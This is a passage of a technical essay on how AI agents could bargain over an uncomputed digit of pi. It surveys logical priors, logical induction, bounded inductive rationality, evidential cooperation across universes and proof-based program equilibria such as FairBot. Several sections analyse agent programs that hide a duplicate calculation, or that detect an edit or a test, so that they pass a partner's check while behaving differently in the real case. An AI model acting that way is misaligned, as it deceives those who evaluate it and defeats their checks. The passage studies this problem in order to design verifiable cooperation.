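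This version can get stuck. Suppose "short" means under 1,000 steps, and the theory leads to a contradiction in 600 steps if we add a certain axiom, and also in 600 steps if we add its negation instead. Combining the two arguments gives a contradiction in the original theory, but it takes about 1,200 steps, so the theory passed the test. We can then add neither the axiom nor its negation. The participants considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but they dropped the idea because they could not see how to guarantee that the probabilities would converge rather than oscillate.

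Their next attempt gave each complete theory a quality between 0 and 1, which was its chance of passing a randomly chosen test of local consistency. A statement's quality was the highest quality of any complete theory containing it. To work out what Omega would predict if a digit were different, they counted "if A were true, B would be true" as correct when "A and B" had the same quality as A alone.

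This definition gives contradictory answers even in simple cases. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, neither proves nor refutes the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Adding that sentence to the axioms gives a consistent theory of quality 1, and so does adding its negation. The definition therefore implies that if the axioms were true, they would be consistent and also inconsistent.

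The third construction samples random proofs in a theory, with probabilities that depend on their length, and discards the invalid ones. It then keeps only the proofs showing that if the agent takes action a, its utility will be some number. The conditional probability of utility u given action a is the share of these proofs, weighted by their probability of being sampled, that conclude the utility is u.

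Proof length matters because anything follows from the assumption that the agent takes an action it does not take. One can simulate the agent to prove that it will not take the action, then assume that it does and derive that its utility will be a million. *Notes on logical priors* calls such proofs spurious. They tend to be long because they include the simulation, whereas a natural proof works out the consequences of the action directly. If each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of coming up, a natural proof of 100 symbols outweighs a spurious one of 110 by 1,024 to 1.

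The same procedure works in a theory that contains a contradiction, such as Peano arithmetic plus a false statement about the billionth digit of pi. In the one-and-ten example, the digit is odd and A wins in one theory, while the digit is even and B wins in the other. If both parties follow the policy of handing over control, the natural proofs give A nothing in the odd theory and 10 units in the even one. With equal weights, A expects 5 units, the same as with a coin. The contradictory theory also allows proofs that A gets a thousand units, but these must include the calculation of the digit to reach the contradiction, so they get very little weight.

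This calculation assumes equal odds rather than deriving them. The construction doesn't specify which theories to include or how to weight them, and two agents built by different people could start from different lists. The weights can also change in use, because the final probabilities come from proofs about the action in question, and a theory in which such proofs come up twice as often counts twice as much. If they came up twice as often in the even theory, A would act as if its chance of losing control were two thirds.

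Another flaw is that an agent who cares equally about both theories will accept an ordinary bet on the digit at good enough odds without calculating the digit first, even if the calculation is easy. The workshop's fix was to let the agent choose a program to run next, which may include the calculation, instead of choosing an answer directly.

Later work on logical priors added requirements. Jeremy Hahn's notes on a December 2013 workshop include the requirement that a reasoner who learns that 90% of a long list of statements are true should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless logical constraints rule this out. Earlier priors by Abram Demski and Marcus Hutter did not meet this requirement. A bargainer using one of those priors could know that half the digits in a batch are odd and still not assign a probability of about 0.5 to any given digit being odd.

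The other requirement matters when one party supplies proofs to the other. *An Untrollable Mathematician* uses "trollability" to mean that someone can keep an agent's beliefs moving up and down, never settling, by choosing which true theorems to reveal and in what order. In a negotiation, the other party could do this. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that prevents it. The prior draws sentences at random, one after another, and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. Beliefs based on it converge to a coherent distribution, so they eventually give a false digit no weight. The prior is therefore better for learning than the workshop's, but it does not preserve the creator's ignorance.

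### Prices that an efficient trader cannot beat

Garrabrant and colleagues derive probabilities from a weakened form of the Dutch book argument. They imagine a market in which a share of a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. The model takes as inputs a slow process that publishes more theorems each day and a class of traders who must choose their orders efficiently. On day n, a trader's calculation may take no more steps than some fixed polynomial in n. The model outputs a price for every sentence on every day.

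"Logical Induction" calculates the value of a trader's holdings under every assignment of true or false to the sentences that makes the theorems published so far true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

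Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 20, the trader has risked about $10. Each share is now worth $1, so each further purchase brings a sure profit of 50 cents. The trader can gain an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount, so a logical inductor cannot have these prices.

The traders' orders must also change continuously with prices. Otherwise, traders could profit at any price from a sentence such as "my price in this market is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or above. If orders vary continuously, a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that for any process that publishes theorems, a computable logical inductor exists.

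Digits of pi that are too expensive to compute in time show how the model produces even odds. Let the nth sentence be "digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is even", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Anyone can write the sentence down, but the theorem that settles it comes long after day n. Assume that the digits are pseudorandom for these traders, meaning that no efficient rule based on the day and the prices can pick out an infinite set of these sentences whose long-run share of truths differs from one half. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 50 cents:

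1. Suppose instead that it is below 49 cents on infinitely many of those days. A trader buys a little of the sentence on such days, but keeps the total spent on unsettled sentences under $1 and waits for old purchases to settle before making new ones.
2. The trader's rule for buying is efficient and uses only the day and the prices. By the assumption about the digits, half of the shares it buys will pay $1 in the long run.
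3. Each share therefore brings in 50 cents on average and costs less than 49, so the average profit per share ends up above one cent. Total profit grows without limit.
4. The trader may have bad luck at first. But since the average eventually stays positive, the total loss on settled shares has a lowest point, and the unsettled shares put less than another $1 at risk. Losses are bounded, so the trader exploits the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor.
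5. If the price is above 51 cents infinitely often, a trader who sells shares makes the same profit. The argument works for any gap, however small, so the price must tend to one half.

The full proof replaces the sharp cut-off at 49 cents with an order that grows smoothly as the price falls. When a theorem settles a particular digit, the price of the claim about that digit moves to zero or one. Garrabrant and colleagues later published a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which gives the general idea behind the proof. If prices fail to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can identify, a trader can use that method to exploit the market.

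A reasoner can be right to give even odds and still look badly calibrated for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on the parity of a single distant digit. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give each sentence 50%, and a logical inductor learns to do so. But after a block of a billion true sentences, the reasoner will have given even odds to all of them. Parties who strike many deals that depend on the same digit should expect similar streaks, and one side could do badly on many deals in a row without having misjudged the odds.

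A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related before it can tell which are true. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor's prices for the three possible outputs eventually add up to about $1, even if there is no proof that the pattern holds for every input. When two agents are programs, these sentences include statements about what the other agent will do. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026), a survey for mathematicians, recommends logical induction for reasoning about such statements. An agent that acts only on a proof that its opponent will cooperate has no basis for acting until it finds the proof, whereas a logical inductor can assign a probability to cooperation in the meantime.

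However, these results hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, even setting every price to zero on the 23rd day, leaves it a logical inductor. So if A and B have to make their deal on the 23rd day, the theory guarantees nothing about the odds they will use. Two logical inductors will eventually agree about long sequences of unpredictable digits, but on any particular day one may assign the digit 50% probability and the other 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues also state that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions.

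The theory also does not cover what would happen if the digit were different. One can condition a logical inductor on a new axiom, and the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of theorems. But suppose the new axiom is "the digit is even" and the digit is odd. The enlarged set will eventually contain both the axiom and its refutation, and then no assignment of true and false will fit it. With no assignments left in which a trader could have unbounded gains, any prices satisfy the definition. The definition therefore does not limit what the paperclip maximiser may believe about the universe in which the staples maximiser won.

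Some programs cooperate if they find a proof, within a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of such a program succeed if the permitted length is large enough, but as of 2026 nobody has determined how large that is for a specific proof system. Levine's survey lists this as a problem that is still open. Levine hopes for an explicit bound, which could be used to set a budget for the proof search.

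### Learning which advice to follow

A bargainer has to choose actions as well as form beliefs. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report that calculating expected utilities from a logical inductor's probabilities fails because it requires claims about what would have happened after actions the agent does not take. They model choice directly, without such claims.

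In this model, an agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward. The model defines no reward for the options the agent did not choose. The agent also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a given time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. This prediction is called a promise.

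An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it satisfies both parts of the rationality criterion. First, it must not overestimate its rewards, so the average of its estimates minus its rewards must not stay above zero in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the hypothesis fails these tests, meaning that the sum of rewards minus promises over them falls towards minus infinity.

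Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses wealth until it can no longer win. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round. Its allowances add up to infinity over time, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another chance. But the total allowance per round, across all hypotheses, shrinks to zero, so the agent's average overestimate does too.

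Bets on the digits of pi show what the criterion achieves. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of pi at position 2^t is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, which is more than the promise, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. It can do that only by betting when x is below 0.5 and taking the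 payment when x is above 0.5.

In this way, the agent reaches sensible decisions about digits of pi without stating a probability. Like a logical inductor, it does so only in the long run, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that it need not get the odds right at the start. The agent must also run for somewhat longer than its hypotheses are allowed to, so no hypothesis within that limit can work by fully simulating a rival that needs as much computation as the agent.

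The model is meant partly for situations in which others predict the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A BRIA gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the sure 0.5 in almost every round. Bargaining raises the same difficulty, because what one party should do may depend on what the other has worked out about it.

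#### The folk theorem

Oesterheld and colleagues next prove a folk theorem for two of these agents playing the same game repeatedly. A player's guaranteed reward is the most it can secure with a fixed choice, whatever the other player does. If a pattern of joint play gives both players more than their guaranteed rewards, some pair of BRIAs will play arbitrarily close to that pattern in the long run. Conversely, a BRIA whose hypotheses include the simplest fixed choices averages at least its guaranteed reward in the limit.

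We can apply this to the one-and-ten example by letting A and B choose, before each new digit is known, whether to keep control or hand it over if they win. Suppose each agent's reward in a round is its expected number of units, scaled down to fit between 0 and 1.

| | B hands over | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 5, 5 | 0, 5.5 |
| A keeps | 5.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each party can guarantee itself 0.5 by keeping control. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to hand over control in almost every round and get 5 each, whereas many standard learning methods lead to mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. But the two BRIAs can also settle on a pattern in which A always hands over control and B does so in one round out of five. A then averages 1 and B averages 5.4. The theorem allows both patterns, so it does not replace a bargaining solution.

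The proof also shows that the good result may need a lot of coordination. In almost every round, both agents hand over control, and each states an estimate only slightly above 0.5, say 0.6. Occasionally one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.6, and in exactly those rounds the other agent keeps control. A hypothesis that recommends keeping control and promises 5.5 gets only 0.5, so the agent has grounds to reject it. But a hypothesis that recommends handing over control and correctly promises 5 also fails, because the agent tests it only in rounds where the other keeps control, so both agents go on estimating 0.6 while they earn about 5.

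Oesterheld and colleagues do this by letting the two agents randomise jointly. Their theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the rationality criterion, but it gives no reason to expect two separately built agents, testing hypotheses on their own schedules, to cooperate.

The agents also care only about the reward in the current round. Suppose they choose after learning the digit. In the rounds A has won, keeping control guarantees A 1 unit, so a BRIA in A's position must average at least 1 over those rounds and will hand over control in at most a vanishing share of them. It can learn to sign a binding deal, but it will not learn to carry out a non-binding one.

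### Thinking as a move with a price

The models so far limit how much an agent can compute. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, lets an agent compute as much as it likes, but computing can lower its utility. Each player chooses a program that reads the player's private information and selects an action. The model also needs a probability distribution over that information and a function that gives the computational cost of running each program on each input. This cost may reflect time, memory or the complexity of the program itself. A player's utility depends on everyone's actions and on these costs. In equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to another program.

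In their introductory example, a player sees a random odd number and may say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. In ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. If computation costs money, the player should do this only when it costs less than $1, because a correct answer earns only $1 more than declining. For long enough numbers, the computation costs more than $1, so the player should decline to answer.

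Penalising agents for computation can remove an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass consider a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalises a program slightly more for randomising than for always making the same move. A best mixture contains only moves that do equally well, so a player who randomises could avoid the extra penalty by always playing one of those moves. Nobody therefore randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them could win by changing its move, so the game has no equilibrium. They also show that equilibria exist in a broad class of finite games if randomising carries no extra penalty.

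The model has a more basic problem when agents bargain over one particular digit of pi. A program that only prints "odd" uses almost no computation, and for the millionth digit it is also correct. The model scores programs by their actual results, so this program is a better choice than any that computes the digit. The prime-number example avoids this problem because the number is random, so no fixed answer is always right. The model can represent ignorance of a digit if its position is random too, but if the position is known, the model treats the player choosing a program as already knowing the digit.

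Oesterheld and colleagues make a related criticism of an older proposal by Stuart Russell and others, which defines the rational agent as the best program from a limited set. They argue that the proposal moves the hard decision from the agent to its designer, who still has to find the best program and may face the same paradoxes. Halpern and Pass give a clear account of when thinking is worth the computation it takes, but someone has to supply the probabilities and know how well each program performs.

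### What each model gives a bargainer

By the time A and B sign an early deal, they need to agree on the odds of one fact. They also need to know by then what they would receive in the case that turns out to be impossible, so that they can assess the deal.

| Model | Odds on a single fact | Odds the other party shares | A payoff for the impossible case | Guarantees in finite time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
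| Workshop's logical prior | Yes, but its designer chooses the weights | Only if both use the same theories and weights | Yes, from short proofs in the false theory | Sampling gives any desired precision, but nothing ensures that the weights are sensible |
| Logical induction | Yes, a price every day | In the limit, for long sequences of unpredictable digits | No, any prices are allowed once the case is refuted | None for any particular day |
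| Bounded inductive rationality | No, only an estimate of the chosen option's reward | No, although both can learn the same average values | No, only chosen options have rewards | None, only long-run averages |
| Games with costly computation | Only for random inputs, with odds supplied from outside | Yes, by assumption | Only if the position of the digit is random | Yes, if an equilibrium exists |

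## Relying on the other party in a case that cannot occur

In a deal over a digit of pi, A gives up control after an odd digit because it believes that B would have done the same after an even one. If the digit is odd, B never holds control, so nobody can observe what B would have done with it. Logic alone can't settle the question either, because any statement that begins "if the digit is even" is true when the digit is odd. That includes both "if the digit is even, B gives up control" and "if the digit is even, B keeps control". A therefore needs some other way to tell whether B is reliable.

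Counterfactual mugging has the same gap, but there the definition of the puzzle has to include how Omega predicts the player's behaviour in the impossible case. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that his bargaining problem needs no such specification. How the staples maximiser would have judged the paperclip maximiser is part of the solution, so the two agents can look for a method of judging each other that works.

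### Editing the other party's program

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov treated the player as a program that Omega can edit. The program contains a procedure, Pi(n), that calculates the nth digit of pi. Take the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Because it is odd, Omega has to decide whether to award the $10,000, and it does so only if the player would have paid $100 after an even digit. Suppose the player's program is:

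`if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then give $100`

With n = 10,001, this program pays. To find out what it would do if the digit were even, Omega replaces the test with the value "false" and runs the rest:

`if false then give $100`

The edited program pays nothing, so the player gets no reward. A program that pays when the digit is even would pass the same test and collect $10,000. If it were asked about the 10,000th digit, which is 8, it would run unedited and lose $100.

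Nesov explained in a comment that this edit puts no contradiction into the program. Omega replaces the calculation of pi with a constant, which produces a different but ordinary program. A could examine B in the same way, by replacing B's calculation of the digit with "even" and checking whether the edited program hands over control.

The editor has to find every place where B's program depends on the digit. Suppose the program calculates the digit twice, once openly and once in hidden code. If both results are even, B keeps control. If the open result is even and the hidden one is odd, B can infer that somebody has edited the program, and it hands over control. The program therefore passes A's test if A changes only the open calculation, even though B would have kept control if the digit had really been even. Nesov recognised that the calculation might be hidden in obfuscated code. He answered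 that the meaning of the question determines what to change, so the editor should change whatever in the program stands for the digit. This aim is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a way to find the hidden calculation.

Wei Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit were even, because the answer depends on how Omega chooses to edit the program. A player who knew Omega's method, and expected a large enough reward, would rewrite itself to get the favourable result. He concluded that if such problems count, no decision procedure is reflectively consistent, meaning that every agent would sometimes want to replace its procedure with another.

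Nesov replied that the cases differ in degree. A coin's result enters the program as an explicit input, and a digit of pi enters through one local procedure, but the oddness of 1 affects almost everything a program does. He still expected the idea to extend to such pervasive facts. The difference in degree may be enough for A and B, since they can write programs in which the digit enters at a single marked place. They would then need to show each other that their programs don't calculate the digit anywhere else.

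Wei Dai distinguished what a program would do if the digit were even from what it would do if told that the digit was even. The second question has an objective answer, because Omega can run the unaltered program on the message "the digit is even", just as it can with a coin. However, the paperclip maximiser in his original story checks the digit itself. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that the question is then undefined, because a player who checks an odd digit finds that it is odd. If the player does not check, Omega can lie. The message version suits parties that cannot calculate the digit or have given up the means to, because a party that can calculate it will recognise a false message as a test.

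The possibility of editing also gives A a reason to hand over control. When A's calculation returns "odd", A may be the original program. Or the digit may be even, and A may be an edited copy that B is running after winning, to see whether A would have kept its side of the deal. Wei Dai suggested that a player in this position should act as if it did not know the digit. The player can do this and still accept that a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise, because it is uncertain only about its own code. This argument works only if A expects B to run such a copy and cannot tell whether it is one.

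### Preferring the shorter proof

Another participant in the 2012 discussion proposed accepting the claim with the shorter proof when two incompatible claims about an impossible case are both provable. This rule requires no editing. Suppose B's program calculates the digit and hands over control if it is even. The proof that B hands over control after an even digit follows the program. As with the logical prior from the MIRI workshop, the rival proof is much longer because it has to calculate the digit to reach a contradiction, so A can count on B.

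The rule can also detect the program that calculates the digit twice. If the digit is even and both calculations are correct, both return "even" and B keeps control. The rule detects B through the shorter proof, as long as proving the two methods correct is easier than calculating the digit.

A critic of the rule asked what would happen if the parity of the digit had a very short proof. An agent might then be unable to arrange a shorter proof that it would pay, and would lose the reward through no fault of its own. The same can happen if the agent is very complicated. If following B's program takes longer than calculating the digit, the shortest proof that B hands over control and the shortest proof that B keeps it both start by calculating the digit, so their lengths depend very little on B.

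The reply was that a logical coin may only work if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agents. If the deciding fact were as simple as 1 = 1, the parties would have known it when the deal was supposed to be made, and would not have made one. This partly answers Wei Dai's question about an agent ignorant of 1+1=2, since no deal conditional on elementary arithmetic would count. But it also rules out some digits of pi. A modern computer finds the millionth digit in about a second, so that digit may be too easy for agents whose decisions take much more computation.

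A more damaging problem arises when an agent's choice depends on what it can prove. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with two options. Option 2 pays 5. Option 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent searches for a proof, up to some length, that taking option 1 leads to 10. If it finds one, it takes option 1, and otherwise it takes option 2. Since mathematicians have good reason to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, option 1 would presumably have paid 10. But there is a short proof that taking it leads to 0:

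1. Suppose the agent takes option 1. Then it has found a proof that option 1 leads to 10.
2. Anyone can check that the search succeeded, so Peano arithmetic also proves that the agent takes option 1. It therefore proves that the agent gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do this only if it is inconsistent. Option 1 therefore pays 0.

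There is also a spurious proof that option 1 leads to 10, which starts by running the agent to show that it takes option 2. But according to the same post, this proof must be longer than the agent's search limit, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken option 1. The rule therefore accepts the wrong claim.

The rule had meanwhile become a conjecture at a MIRI workshop, and this was one of two counterexamples to it. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a new measure of the distance between statements to save the conjecture, but according to an update to the post, this version fails too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction that, unlike the original, gives definite answers about impossible cases, although it needs something more general than a probability distribution. The counterexamples are a reason to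 doubt that these answers are always right.

A program that calculates a digit and then hands over control does not search for proofs about itself, so the counterexample does not apply to it. The danger is greater for a program that hands over control only after proving something about its partner, because the partner may be searching for proofs about that program.

### Letting the place in pi vary

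Nesov's suggestion of treating the digit's position as random avoids impossible cases. To learn what a player does after an even digit, Omega can set n to 10,000 and run the program unchanged. The test for an odd digit then returns "false" because the 10,000th digit is even. B's hidden calculation no longer helps it, because both calculations return "even" and the run shows B keeping control. A can run B's program at as many digit positions as it likes.

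This requires that something actually selects which digit to use, without favouring either party. One participant in the 2012 discussion argued that a logical coin, unlike a quantum one, therefore forces the player to ask how Omega works. Somebody replied that Omega might be hard-wired to use the millionth digit. The first participant answered that the player then needs a probability for worlds where that is so. Nesov had ruled out the problem by stipulating that Omega's decision to run the game does not depend on the digit.

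A can expect to gain from exchanging control even if it strongly suspects that Omega rigged the choice of digit. Suppose A believes with probability s that Omega searched for a digit that lets A win, and otherwise believes that Omega picked the place at random. B then wins with probability (1 − s)/2. In the one-and-ten example, A expects 5(1 − s) units from a full exchange of control and (1 + s)/2 if both parties keep what they win. The exchange is better for A as long as s is below 9/11, or about 82%. With the much larger gains in Wei Dai's problem, A should accept even if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that the choice was fair.

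The selection can also make the odds uneven. If Omega used first digits of large powers of two instead of digits of pi, about 39% of the digits would be even, because small first digits are more common. A would win 61% of the time and expect 3.9 units from the exchange, compared with 0.61 from keeping control, so A would still accept the deal.

### Trading with agents elsewhere

Another real case may exist outside the agents' own universe. A commenter in the 2012 discussion supposed that Omega plays such games in very many universes, and that the two agents' roles are reversed in about half of them. A paperclip maximiser that hands over control could then expect staples maximisers elsewhere to do the same and make paperclips. Pi would not matter, because the argument works equally well if Omega gives control to the first agent it meets.

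The commenter noticed that the argument depends on what the agents want. Suppose one wants papers labeled "the millionth digit is odd", the other wants papers labeled "the millionth digit is even", and Omega gives control to whichever is right. The digit is the same in every universe, so the same agent wins everywhere and has nobody to trade with. An agent that wants as many paperclips and as few staples as possible has a different problem if its counterpart wants the reverse, because every gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

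*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formally models trade between agents that cannot communicate or affect one another. Each agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. Treutlein assumes evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. If A's handing over control is good evidence that agents like B do the same, A has a reason to hand it over even though it can't influence them.

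In the model, n players live in separate universes. Chance gives each player a type, which consists of its values and its options, according to a prior distribution that all players share. A player knows its own type and uses it to update its beliefs about everyone else's. If α is a plan that assigns an action to each type, a player of type t expects

EU_t(α) = α_t,t + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) α_t′,t.

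Here α_t′,t is the utility that one player of type t′ produces for a player of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any particular other player being of type t′. The sum is over all types. When n is large, a player's utility depends almost entirely on the other players rather than on what it does for itself in its own universe. The formula assumes that the contributions from each universe can be added together, which excludes an agent that cares about average happiness across all universes.

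Treutlein selects a plan using Nash's bargaining solution, raising each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability. The disagreement point is usually the outcome in which each agent serves only its own values.

#### How the gains shrink

Treutlein works through a case with two equally common types. Each player divides its resources between its own goal and the other type's goal, with diminishing returns to both. Let p be the probability that a player gives to another player sharing its type. If utility is the square root of the resources spent, each type's proportional gain from trade is

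√(1 − 2p(1 − p)) / p − 1.

If utility is instead the logarithm of the resources, the gains shrink more slowly. The table applies Treutlein's two formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

| Chance that another player shares one's type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

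With square-root returns, lowering the belief in the other type from 50% to 25% removes almost nine tenths of the gain. Treutlein follows Armstrong in calling this a double decrease. A player that thinks the other type is rarer expects less benefit from that type's help, and under the Nash solution each type also gives the other a smaller share of its resources.

The one-and-ten example has constant returns, so the pattern is different. Suppose each winner thinks that a fraction q of the winners elsewhere are of the other type. Per universe, it expects 10q units if everyone hands over control and 1 − q if everyone keeps it. The exchange raises its expectation from 0.5 to 5 when q is one half, but only from 0.9 to 1 when q is one tenth. Below one eleventh, there is no gain. An agent should therefore refuse if it believes that it is in the usual role and that there are few reversed cases elsewhere.

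#### Unstable agreements

Trade across universes also involves more than two parties, and some of them may prefer a smaller agreement. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 units each if each serves only itself. Players 1 and 2 can help each other and player 3 efficiently, but player 3 can do little for them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Players 1 and 2 would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other, so they have a reason to leave player 3 out. An agreement in which they get 5 each and player 3 gets 3 is stable.

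Sometimes no stable agreement leaves everyone at least as well off as the disagreement point. In a second example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if they all act selfishly. Players 1 and 2 can each get 8 by working together, but player 3 then gets at most 5. No agreement can give player 3 its 15 and the other two 8 each. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the selfish outcome as the disagreement point. When contributions add up across universes, a stable agreement always exists if players left out of a coalition might form their own coalitions but make no threats.

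Treutlein also proves that the Nash solution is compatible with a consistent set of beliefs. In a dependency equilibrium, Wolfgang Spohn's concept, each player's action is the best one given what that action indicates about everyone else's. Any plan that gives every type at least as much as the selfish outcome is a dependency equilibrium if each player believes that, if it departed from the plan, the others would turn out to be selfish too. If the players' choices are independent, the selfish outcome is the only equilibrium. But the result covers too many plans to show which beliefs are justified.

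Trading with real agents elsewhere avoids the impossible digit, but A's beliefs about similarity raise a related difficulty. A has to estimate what a similar but not identical program does, given that A's own program hands over control. Both programs are fixed, so A is estimating facts that already follow from their code. Treutlein says that determining such beliefs involves open problems, including some in logical uncertainty. The results also depend on the shared prior, and Treutlein warns that dropping it could undermine the whole analysis.

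### Programs that read each other

If A can read B's program, it does not need to guess how similar the two of them are. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In a prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself form such an equilibrium, because the program defects against anything else. However, it also defects against a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently.

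FairBot avoids that weakness by looking at behaviour. It cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it. Levine presents the theorem of Barász and colleagues that two FairBots cooperate. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic proves that a sentence is true if it is provable, then Peano arithmetic also proves the sentence itself. If the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot will find the proof it is looking for and cooperate, so the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about what the programs do.

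#### When the promise depends on a digit

We can adapt FairBot to the deal between A and B. If A wins, it searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that B hands over control if the digit is even. If A finds one, it hands over control. B's program does the same with the roles reversed. The cooperative half of the theorem still holds. A proof of the sentence "if the digit is odd, A hands over control, and if it is even, B does" would give each program the proof it needs, so Löb's argument works without anyone calculating the digit. The maximum length has to be large enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem to apply.

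The protection against cheats does not hold in general. Suppose B always keeps control and the digit is odd. If A's search is long enough, A can calculate the digit and prove that B hands over control if the digit is even, which is true only because the digit is not even. A then gives up control and gets nothing in return. The theorem's assumption still holds, since Peano arithmetic has proved nothing false, but the statement A proved does not protect it because it concerns a case that cannot occur.

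A shorter proof search would protect A. There is a short proof, from B's code, that B keeps control if the digit is even. Combining this with any proof that B hands over control in that case would prove that the digit is odd. So if every proof that the digit is odd is well beyond A's limit, A will not be falsely reassured. The limit must be long enough to allow cooperation but too short to calculate the digit. The length needed for cooperation is still unknown, so we cannot say whether any limit meets both conditions for the millionth digit. If the parties can choose the digit, they can pick one much further out.

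They could also have the result announced as an input. Whether B's program hands over control when it receives the message "even" is then an ordinary fact about a computation, whatever the digit is, and FairBot's theorem applies to it directly. But the program with the hidden calculation can still cheat. It keeps control if the digit really is even, but if the digit is odd, it detects that the message "even" is hypothetical and hands over control, which A can prove with a long enough search. A again has to judge B without being able to calculate the digit.

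In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check results about such limited searches. Their proof system consists of Peano arithmetic and an axiom about the two actions, and they assume that it proves only true statements. They stress that failing to find a proof is different from proving that none exists. The failure can be proved, but that proof may be too long for the same search limit. B therefore cannot always verify that A's search would fail, even when it would.

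Duclaux and colleagues also showed what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Neither program refers to payoffs, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. The first cannot cooperate with a defector, so it defects and the second cooperates, whatever the search limit. A party that trusts its partner until it finds evidence of cheating can therefore lose to one that first demands proof of cooperation.

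All of this requires A to see the relevant part of B's program. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever its program and whatever information it might receive, it could switch to another program that takes any action it wants and looks the same to its opponent. If both players can do this, the pure program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the one-and-ten example, both would keep control. Testing B on sample inputs is not enough if B can tell the tests from the real case, which it may be able to do by calculating the digit.

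#### Simulating instead of proving

A program can also run its partner instead of proving something about it. Caspar Oesterheld's version of FairBot cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise does whatever its partner does against it. The unconditional cooperation stops two copies from simulating each other forever. With ε at 1%, the chain of simulations contains about 100 calls on average. Against a B that always keeps control, A hands over control by mistake in only 1% of the cases it wins. But to simulate B after an even digit, A still has to edit B's program or send it a false message, so simulation does not settle what the impossible case means.

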